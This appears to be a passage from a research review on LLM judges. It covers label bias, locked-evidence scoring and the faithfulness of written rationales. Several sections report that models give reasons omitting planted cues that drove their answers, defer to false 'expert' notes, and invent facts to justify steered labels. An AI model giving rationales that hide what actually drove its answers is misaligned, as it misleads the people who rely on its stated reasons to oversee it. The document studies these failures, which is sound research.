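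By the same calculation, at most 20% of Gemma's direct verdicts could differ between the true and swapped conditions, 38% of Llama's, 50% of Qwen's and none of Zephyr's. After the correction, all five judges changed their verdicts far more often than these limits allow. The second turn itself probably had an effect, since correcting the information may also hint that the answer was wrong. A control in which the second message repeats the original labels and asks for another verdict would show how many changes come from being asked again.

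This calculation assumes that "summary 1" means the same text in both conditions. The paper says it does, but it also says the judges favoured the side indicated by the swapped labels, which would be summary 2. If the counts followed the label, the judges did too, and that alone would explain the high revision rates.

The low figures for the locked form are also hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't report whether the judge rewrote its notes after the correction. If the old notes stayed in place, the verdict could not change much, even if the wrong label had slanted those notes. The comparison between separate conditions doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that the locked form is less affected by labels.

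### Respectable reasons for an irrelevant preference

Tapwal and colleagues also padded one summary with redundant text or made its tone more confident, without changing its facts. These changes shifted the criteria-guided form's verdicts most often. Padding moved 9% to 14% of them towards the padded summary, compared with 4% to 11% for the direct form and 0% to 2% for the locked form. The figures for confident tone were almost the same.

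The result for padding is especially odd because conciseness was one of the criteria, so a judge that applied them properly should have given the padded summary a lower score.

Criteria can make an irrelevant preference easier to defend because most differences between two texts count as a strength under one criterion or another. Suppose the shop asks a judge to compare two equally good replies to the complaint about the glasses, one longer than the other. If a label says that a senior manager wrote the longer reply, the judge can praise it for being complete, and if the label is moved to the shorter reply, the judge can praise that one for being concise. In both cases the judge cites a real criterion and a real feature of the reply, and doesn't mention the manager.

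When the two summaries were identical but their labels differed, the judges called a tie at least 97.6% of the time. This result fits this account and suggests that labels affect the verdict only when the texts differ, though the paper doesn't say which procedure it used for that test.

People do something similar. *Constructed Criteria*, a psychology article about hiring, reports that participants choosing between a man and a woman for a gender-stereotyped job redefined the job's requirements to match the credentials of the candidate they favoured. Participants who committed to the criteria before learning the applicants' gender did not discriminate.

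The timing of that commitment matters for locked evidence. The printed prompt for the locked form puts the labels next to the summaries, so the judge sees them before writing its notes. Locking can stop a judge from changing its evidence to suit a verdict, but it can't undo a label's influence on that evidence. Hiding the labels while the judge writes its notes would be the closest equivalent to the hiring remedy. If the labels aren't needed for the verdict, leaving them out altogether is simpler.

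Labels saying who produced a text can also affect the scores of larger and newer models when they rate by criteria. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rate sets of story ingredients on four criteria. Every set came from the same pool of ready-made sentences, so writing style could not reveal which model had chosen it. Calling a set "your own selection" instead of another model's raised the average score on every criterion, by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, while who had actually chosen the set made almost no difference.

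However, the printed prompt for the criteria-guided method puts the verdict before the explanation. According to the paper, the judge scores each criterion before deciding, but the prompt doesn't include an instruction to do so. If the judges were given this prompt, they wrote nothing about the criteria before reaching a verdict, and the method was a score-first prompt with a short rubric. Its failure would not be evidence against working through the criteria first, which helped Mahmud's weaker judges when they checked chip designs.

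The judge's size also matters. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges for research agents, finds that scoring by separate dimensions is most useful when the judge is strong enough to apply them reliably. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters may not be strong enough.

### An implausible measure of changed explanations

Tapwal and colleagues also measured how much the explanations changed when the labels changed but the verdict didn't. They turned each explanation into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated

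δ = (1 − cos) / 2,

where cos is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Identical explanations therefore have a δ of 0.

The reported averages lie between 0.75 and 0.81. Since cos = 1 − 2δ, the average similarity would be between −0.50 and −0.62. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same pair of summaries would share most of their subject matter, so such low similarity is hard to believe. In the padding test, the same measure gives values of 0.08 to 0.28, or similarities of 0.84 to 0.44, which are much more plausible.

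Perhaps the high figures are the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the paper also defines. Either way, they aren't good evidence that the judges rewrote their reasons almost completely.

### What might have made the locked form steadier

The ties may explain this robustness, since a judge that always called a tie would seem perfectly robust, as it would in SAGE. Calling ties was mostly right for these summaries, but the paper doesn't show that a judge using the locked form would pick the better summary when there was one. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) found a similar problem in fact-checking. Having judges break down the evidence before the verdict made them less likely to take a side when the evidence was mixed, but partly because they called evidence conflicting more often in general, even when it was one-sided.

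Scoring the summaries separately instead of choosing between them could produce both the ties and the robustness without locked notes. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave four open models pairs of answers that followed their instructions equally well. When the models scored each answer separately, 85% to 93% of the pairs tied, close to the locked form's rate. When they compared the answers directly, 2% to 7% tied. In a second test, making the losing answer more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering changed the preference in about 9% of cases with separate scores and 35% with direct comparison.

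The match isn't exact, since Tapwal and colleagues' judges saw both summaries together before scoring them. Chae and colleagues also found that numerical scores can still change with a label. But a small shift on one criterion may not change a whole-number score, in which case the summaries stay tied.

Requiring evidence seems less likely to explain much on its own. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that could run code and inspect files to check whether an AI agent had completed a task. They added a false note saying that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the judge, reversed 18% of the verdicts it had got right without the note. A checklist that required specific evidence for every requirement reduced this only to 16%, while a one-line warning not to rely on earlier verdicts reduced it to 5%. The warning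 had an advantage because the researchers wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would see.

In two thirds to three quarters of the harmful changes the two Claude judges made, the judge had investigated and stated the right conclusion, but then deferred to the note. More evidence wouldn't have helped in these cases.

The most direct test of locking had a negative result. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 compare 1,500 pairs of answers in both orders. In the locked procedure, the model recorded the criteria and evidence in one call, then gave its verdict in a new call that contained that record but not the answers. The table shows agreement with human preferences and how often swapping the answers changed the verdict, both in per cent.

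| Procedure | Claude, agreement | Claude, changed | GPT-5, agreement | GPT-5, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation and verdict | 75.3 | 10.9 | 75.8 | 8.3 |
| Criteria, exact evidence and verdict in one call | 76.0 | 9.4 | 75.6 | 7.8 |
| Locked evidence | 71.7 | 18.9 | 70.0 | 15.9 |
| Locked evidence, each answer assessed separately | 67.3 | 18.6 | 69.2 | 12.7 |

Asking for evidence in a single call made almost no difference. Compared with that single call, fixing the evidence before the verdict made both judges agree less with people and roughly doubled their sensitivity to order. It also more than doubled Claude's output tokens.

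Singh suggests that the record leaves out distinctions or keeps traces of the original order, and that the final call can't correct these problems because it doesn't see the answers. But Singh acknowledges that the procedure also adds a call and separates the evidence from the decision, so the missing answers may not be the whole cause. Ties could also contribute, because Singh used only pairs in which people preferred one answer, so every tie lowered agreement.

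These results don't directly contradict Tapwal and colleagues'. Singh tested order instead of labels, used much stronger models, and hid the original answers from the final call. Tapwal and colleagues' printed prompt contains the summaries as well as the scoring instructions, so their judges may have been able to reread the summaries while scoring. Still, robustness to labels doesn't guarantee robustness to order, and it may be safer to give the judge a locked record alongside the texts than in place of them.

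### An experiment to separate the explanations

An ablation changes one part of a procedure at a time to find out which parts matter. For the locked form, it could start from the printed criteria-guided prompt and add the other parts in turn:

| Version of the procedure | What the comparison with the row above tests |
|---|---|
| Verdict, then an explanation using the four criteria | Starting point |
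| Notes on the criteria, then a verdict | Writing the reasons first |
| The same, with a quotation in every note | Quotation |
| The same, with the verdict in a second turn | Using several turns |
| The same, with no changes allowed to the notes | Fixed notes |
| The same, with scores that software adds up to get the verdict | Numerical aggregation |

The summaries should stay visible in the second turn, except in a separate version that could remove them to test Singh's explanation. Some parts may work only together, so a larger study would also test combinations. Testing the adding up of scores without any notes would be especially informative, since Tripathi and colleagues' results suggest that adding up scores could account for much of the gain.

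Each version should run once with ties allowed and once with a forced choice. If labels swayed the locked form as much as the others when it had to choose, its robustness would come mainly from calling ties. The test also needs pairs in which one summary has a planted mistake, such as a wrong date, to detect a judge that has merely learned to call ties. A useful judge should prefer the correct summary whichever label it carries.

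Each version would need to be tested with several wordings. It would also need repeated runs, because neither Tapwal and colleagues nor Singh reports how closely repeated runs agree. A version with no locked notes and a single added sentence telling the judge to ignore the labels would show whether the whole procedure is worth the extra effort.

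## Whether the written reasons produce the rating

Reasons written before a score can influence it, but the model may already be likely to give that score before it writes them. On several simple classification tasks, researchers could predict a model's label from its internal activity before it wrote any reasons. On one of those tasks, the same models usually changed a correct label when researchers replaced the models' reasons with an argument for the wrong label. Written reasons may therefore affect a model's answer even when it could have answered without them. Much of the other evidence comes from question answering, and very little comes from ratings on a scale.

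### Faithful reasons and plausible ones

Suppose the shop's judge gives the complaint about the smashed glasses a 4, with the rationale that the shop has ignored two messages. The rationale is plausible because it fits the complaint and most readers would accept it. It is faithful only if the ignored messages helped determine the score. If the judge still gives a 4 after the shop deletes the sentence about the messages, something else probably determined the score.

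*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four requirements for a faithful account. Each step has to matter to the conclusion, the conclusion has to depend on the steps, the account has to include every important cause, and the reasoning should be sound. The last is debatable, because a judge that misreads the rubric could still report its misreading accurately. Barez and colleagues concede that it isn't a strict requirement.

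Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that a post-hoc rationale isn't necessarily unfaithful. The ignored messages might make a 4 almost certain before the judge writes anything, and a rationale that then cites them is accurate even though it doesn't change the rating.

Researchers mainly use four tests:

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
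|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasons short and ask for the answer | Whether the model needed the missing part | Whether the reasons describe the decision correctly |
| Replace the reasons with an argument for another label | Whether written reasons can change the answer | Whether the model's own reasons normally do |
| Plant a cue, such as an expert's opinion, and look for it in the reasons | Whether the reasons omit a known influence | Whether the reasons the model did write had any effect |
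| Predict the answer from internal activity before the reasons | Whether the answer was already likely | Whether the early leaning caused the answer |

### Removing or spoiling the reasons

Lanham and colleagues ran the first two kinds of test on a 175-billion-parameter chat model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one experiment, they cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, they put a mistake into one sentence and had the model continue from there. The table gives the share of answers that changed in four of the eight sets, averaged over the positions of the cut or mistake.

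| Questions | Reasoning cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| Logic problems | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| Choosing the best ending for a text | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The model relied on its reasoning for algebra but hardly at all for easy science. On the logic problems, reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only a point. Most of the classification experiments measured only accuracy, so they may not show how much a rationale changes the answers.

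On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a smaller model, with 13 billion parameters, more often than it changed those of the large one. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies less on its reasoning when it can already answer without it. If that still holds, a strong current model rating a two-sentence complaint may rely little on its rationale.

These tests have to remove the conclusion as well as the argument. Lanham and colleagues' model almost always stated its answer in its last few steps. Xu found the same problem in fact-checking, where the judge stated its conclusion in prose before it reached the verdict field, and the verdict only repeated it. If a rationale ends with "so this deserves a 4", changing the 4 to a 3 will probably change the score, but that mostly shows that the model can copy a number from the rationale.

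### Labels that were predictable in advance

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five small open models on four tasks that required choosing between two labels: whether a statement contained an anachronism, whether a social behaviour was acceptable, whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and whether a conclusion followed from its premises. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers trained a probe on the model's internal activity at that final colon to predict the label the model would give after its reasons.

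The table shows the probe's AUC on new items. AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen "yes" above a randomly chosen "no", so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Model | Anachronisms | Social behaviour | Sport | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 |
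| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 |

Gemma 2 2B labeled only 77% of the anachronisms correctly, so a probe that predicted its labels almost perfectly must have predicted its mistakes too. The probe therefore wasn't simply detecting the correct answer, which good reasoning would also have reached.

Judging social behaviour is the task most like rating a complaint, and the reasons had little effect on accuracy there. They raised it by 2.6 points for one model and lowered it slightly for the other four. On logic, where the labels were hardest to predict, the reasons raised accuracy by at least 10 points for three of the five models.

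Cox and colleagues didn't measure whether repeated runs agree, but their result suggests that runs probably would agree on the anachronisms and social behaviour, because the label depends so little on which reasons the model writes. They sampled at temperature 0.7, so a second run would usually have produced different reasons. If different reasons had often led to different labels, no probe could have predicted the labels almost perfectly.

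But being able to predict a label from a model's early activity doesn't always mean the label is already fixed. For Gemma 2 9B on logic, the probe reached 0.878, yet reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. The early activity may have contained information that the model could use only by working through the problem.

Cox and colleagues then took 50 correct answers for each model and task and replaced the reasons with three dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the labels changed. Far more changed when they inserted reasons with a mistake that implied the opposite label, including over half of the anachronism labels for every model. This suggests one way a rationale could make ratings less consistent. The shop's judge might reliably give the glasses complaint a 3 without writing reasons, but when it writes them, it might occasionally say wrongly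 that the customer was cut and give the complaint a 5.

In a further experiment, the researchers pushed the models' internal activity towards the opposite label. This flipped more answers than random pushes of the same strength, and the reasons often changed to fit the new label. One model defended its answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the models stated true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. The researchers applied the push while the models wrote both the reasons and the answer, so the experiment shows that this pattern of activity can control the label. It doesn't establish whether the pattern's state before the first word normally does so.

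In a study of emotions and moral judgements, *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues, 2024) similarly reports that larger models' reasoning mostly reproduced their priors, despite the evidence in the prompt.

In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) used a probe to predict whether swapping two answers would change an LLM judge's verdict. The probe's AUC was between 0.62 and 0.85 for four small judges, higher than for a combination of visible signs such as the judge's stated confidence. The researchers recorded the judge's activations after it had written brief reasons, just before the verdict, so the results can't show which answer it favoured before it wrote the reasons. Recording the activations at that earlier point as well would be an easy extension, and would test for the early leaning on a real judging task.

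### When reasoning guides the answer

How much a model uses its reasoning depends on its training and on the difficulty of the question. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers before and after reasoning on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the sets were of types where reasoning usually helps little. Ordinary chat models changed 25% of their answers and reasoning models 24%. Distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger reasoning model's output, changed 65%.

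Reasoning can contribute to an answer without changing it, by ruling out an alternative. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore also tracked the probability of the final answer after every reasoning step. For the chat models, it stayed mostly flat, except on difficult questions such as graduate-level science. For the distilled models, it rose clearly, often only at the last step.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On questions that mainly required recall, a probe could predict the final answer near the start of the reasoning, well before another model could infer it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the model reading R1's reasoning improved at almost the same rate, which suggests that R1 was still working out its answer. This pattern was weaker for GPT-OSS.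 Stopping the models once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

These are results from question answering, but they fit Mahmud's chip-design checks, where writing the reasons first helped the weaker judges.

### Planting a cue

The best-known evidence that written reasons don't always produce the answer comes from prompts with planted cues. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, wrote multiple-choice prompts in which the correct option was in the same position in every worked example. As Barez and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position for the new question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed reasons for their wrong answers but never mentioned the pattern.

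In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put a suggested answer in the prompt. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found a higher rate for R1, which described the cue's influence in 59% of the cases where the cue had affected its answer, compared with 7% for a non-reasoning DeepSeek model. Reasoning models may well acknowledge such influences more often, but the difference between 39% and 59% suggests that the rate depends heavily on the choice of cues or the rule for what counts as a mention.

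Some cue-driven answers can be predicted before the model starts reasoning. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to predict when a cue would change a model's answer, with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.82 on multiple-choice questions. The most effective cue was an answer that appeared to come from the model itself, followed by a request to explain it. Models also followed cues more often on commonsense questions than on algebra. Ratings may have both problems, since a prompt may include an earlier verdict and standards are often loose.

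Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a rationale can leave out a cue and still be partly faithful. Any short account of a model's computation has to omit something. They use mediation analysis to separate the effect that a cue has directly from the effect it has through the written reasons:

direct effect = average of p(prompt with cue, original reasons) − p(original prompt, original reasons)

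indirect effect = average of p(original prompt, reasons written with cue) − p(original prompt, original reasons)

Here p is the probability of the answer that the cue suggests. Suppose the shop adds a note that a senior manager considers the glasses complaint serious, and measures the probability of a 4 (the figures are invented):

| Prompt | Reasons | Probability of a 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the note | Written without the note | 0.20 |
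| With the note | Written without the note | 0.30 |
| Without the note | Written with the note | 0.55 |

The direct effect is 0.10 and the indirect effect is 0.35, so the note works mainly by changing the reasons. Perhaps it leads the judge to emphasize the ignored messages. The written reasons help produce the 4 even if they never mention the manager, but someone who reads only the rationale won't learn why the judge emphasized the messages.

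When the cue was a professor's supposed opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects of this kind in all three small models they tested. When the answer was in the prompt's metadata, the direct effect was usually larger. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found that the reasoning's influence on the answer did not always match its faithfulness. In some distilled models, reasoning that never mentioned the cue still guided the model towards the suggested answer. In reasoning models, the answer could be likely from the start even when the reasoning acknowledged the cue.

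Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is less convincing. When they sampled reasons 16 times per case, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once in nearly 90% of cases. But the other two small models stayed below 50%, and repeated sampling barely helped with less obvious cues. Someone checking a rating also normally reads one set of reasons, not 16. The model used to detect the mentions was unreliable too. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones.

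### Does the starting belief predict the revision?

A model's reasoning can also reinforce its first opinion. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) measure this in *Martingale Score* with a principle from probability theory. If someone weighs evidence properly, their current belief should not predict the direction in which they will revise it. Someone who expects to be more confident after further thought already has a reason to be more confident now.

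Let b be the starting belief on each question, as a probability, and d the change after reasoning. The principle says that the average of d should be zero whatever the value of b. The Martingale Score is the slope of a straight line fitted to the changes:

M = Σ(dᵢ − d̄)(bᵢ − b̄) / Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²,

where b̄ and d̄ are averages over the questions. A positive M means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall.

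Suppose two judges estimate the probability that each of four complaints deserves a refund, and both start from the same beliefs:

| Complaint | Starting belief | Change, first judge | Change, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | −0.1 |
| D | 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

For the first judge, the numerator is 0.03 + 0 + 0 + 0.03 = 0.06 and the denominator is 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.20, so M is 0.3. Its beliefs move further in the direction they already leaned. The second judge revises more often, but its changes have no linear relation to its starting beliefs, so M is 0.

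He and colleagues tested six models on forecasts, on contested questions from the forum r/ChangeMyView, and on the judging task of deciding whether a conference should accept a scientific paper, given its abstract and reviews. GPT-4o read the models' reasoning and estimated the belief expressed at each step. Its estimates correlated with those of two human raters at 0.88 and 0.72.

With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. The average score per step was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested questions. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking made little difference overall. Higher scores went with lower accuracy on forecasts. He and colleagues could not show this for paper decisions, and they suspect the official decisions are too noisy to serve as a standard.

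The three negative scores are puzzling because they all came from decisions on papers made under a prompt that told the model to stick to its first opinion, which should have produced the highest scores. The measure also depends on how strongly the text expresses a belief. A model that begins with "this looks promising" and ends with "accept" may have held the same opinion throughout and only stated it more firmly at the end.

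The Martingale Score doesn't detect every post-hoc rationale either. A judge that never changed its belief would have d = 0 on every item and so a score of 0, the same as an ideal reasoner, even though its reasons had no effect. The cutting and replacing tests detect this kind of reasoning, which doesn't change the answer, while the score detects reasoning that strengthens an existing opinion.

### How explanations affect the people who read them

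An explanation can make people more willing to accept a wrong answer. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people classify the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. People using the system did better than people or the system alone, but explanations did not increase that improvement.

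In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) similarly found that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's uncertainty brought people's confidence closer to the answers' actual accuracy.

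Neither experiment used an LLM judge, so the size of the effect on ratings is unknown. But a shop that asks staff to approve its judge's scores should expect some of them to accept a wrong score more readily when it comes with a fluent justification. The shop could have staff rate a sample of complaints before they see the judge's score and reasons.

Researchers also take written reasons at face value. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that mention chain of thought in their abstracts. In 217 of them, a central claim depended on the written reasoning accurately describing how the model reached its answer. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

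Passages that drive a classifier's decision can have the opposite problem, which is that experts disagree with them. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* studied a small language model, trained on legal texts, that predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. The model wrote no reasons, so two algorithms picked out the passages that mattered most to its prediction. The better one, MaRC, scored 0.61 on a measure of whether the passages alone supported the model's prediction, compared with 0.25 for random passages.

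A legal expert then read only the selected passages from ten cases. In seven of them, the expert found that MaRC's selection neither supported the finding of a violation nor gave enough information to reach one. The same was true of the other algorithm's selection in nine cases. Many of the passages were scraps such as "stated that, based", and some stopped just before a crucial legal term. A second expert had chosen whole paragraphs that kept the events in order, and this selection was much more useful than MaRC's, though shorter in total (3,959 tokens against 5,183).

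Ten cases and one expert's opinion can't give a precise failure rate. The second expert also knew that the court had found a violation, which the task required but which made it easier to choose convincing passages. Still, the study shows why text that is sufficient for a classifier may not justify the decision to a lawyer. The classifier can exploit word patterns that mean nothing to a lawyer, who needs facts that connect to a legal rule. A chatbot's rationale usually reads much better than the classifier's, but that isn't evidence that it reports what drove the decision.

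### What a post-hoc rationale is still good for

A rationale that didn't influence the score can still help someone find a mistake. If the shop's judge writes that the customer received a refund, anyone can check the complaint and see that it mentions no refund. This works whether the judge wrote the false statement before or after settling on a score. Mahmud's models sometimes contradicted a verdict they had just given, which could have alerted a reviewer.

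*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) reports that even a simple separate model can detect systematic differences between the explanations that language models give for correct and incorrect labels. These differences could help the shop choose which ratings a person should check, but they wouldn't show why the judge gave those ratings.

An early leaning can also be right. Lanham and colleagues' model answered 96% of the easy science questions correctly without any reasoning, and Cox and colleagues' models judged 79% to 90% of the social behaviours correctly when they gave only a label. People recognise an obviously angry message before they can list the words that make it angry. The danger is greatest when the leaning is wrong, because a model may invent a fact to support it, as the steered model did with Messi.

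The shop can therefore use a rationale to check whether it describes the complaint and the rubric correctly. To find out whether a detail the rationale doesn't mention, such as the customer's name, is affecting the scores, the shop would have to change that detail and run the judge again.
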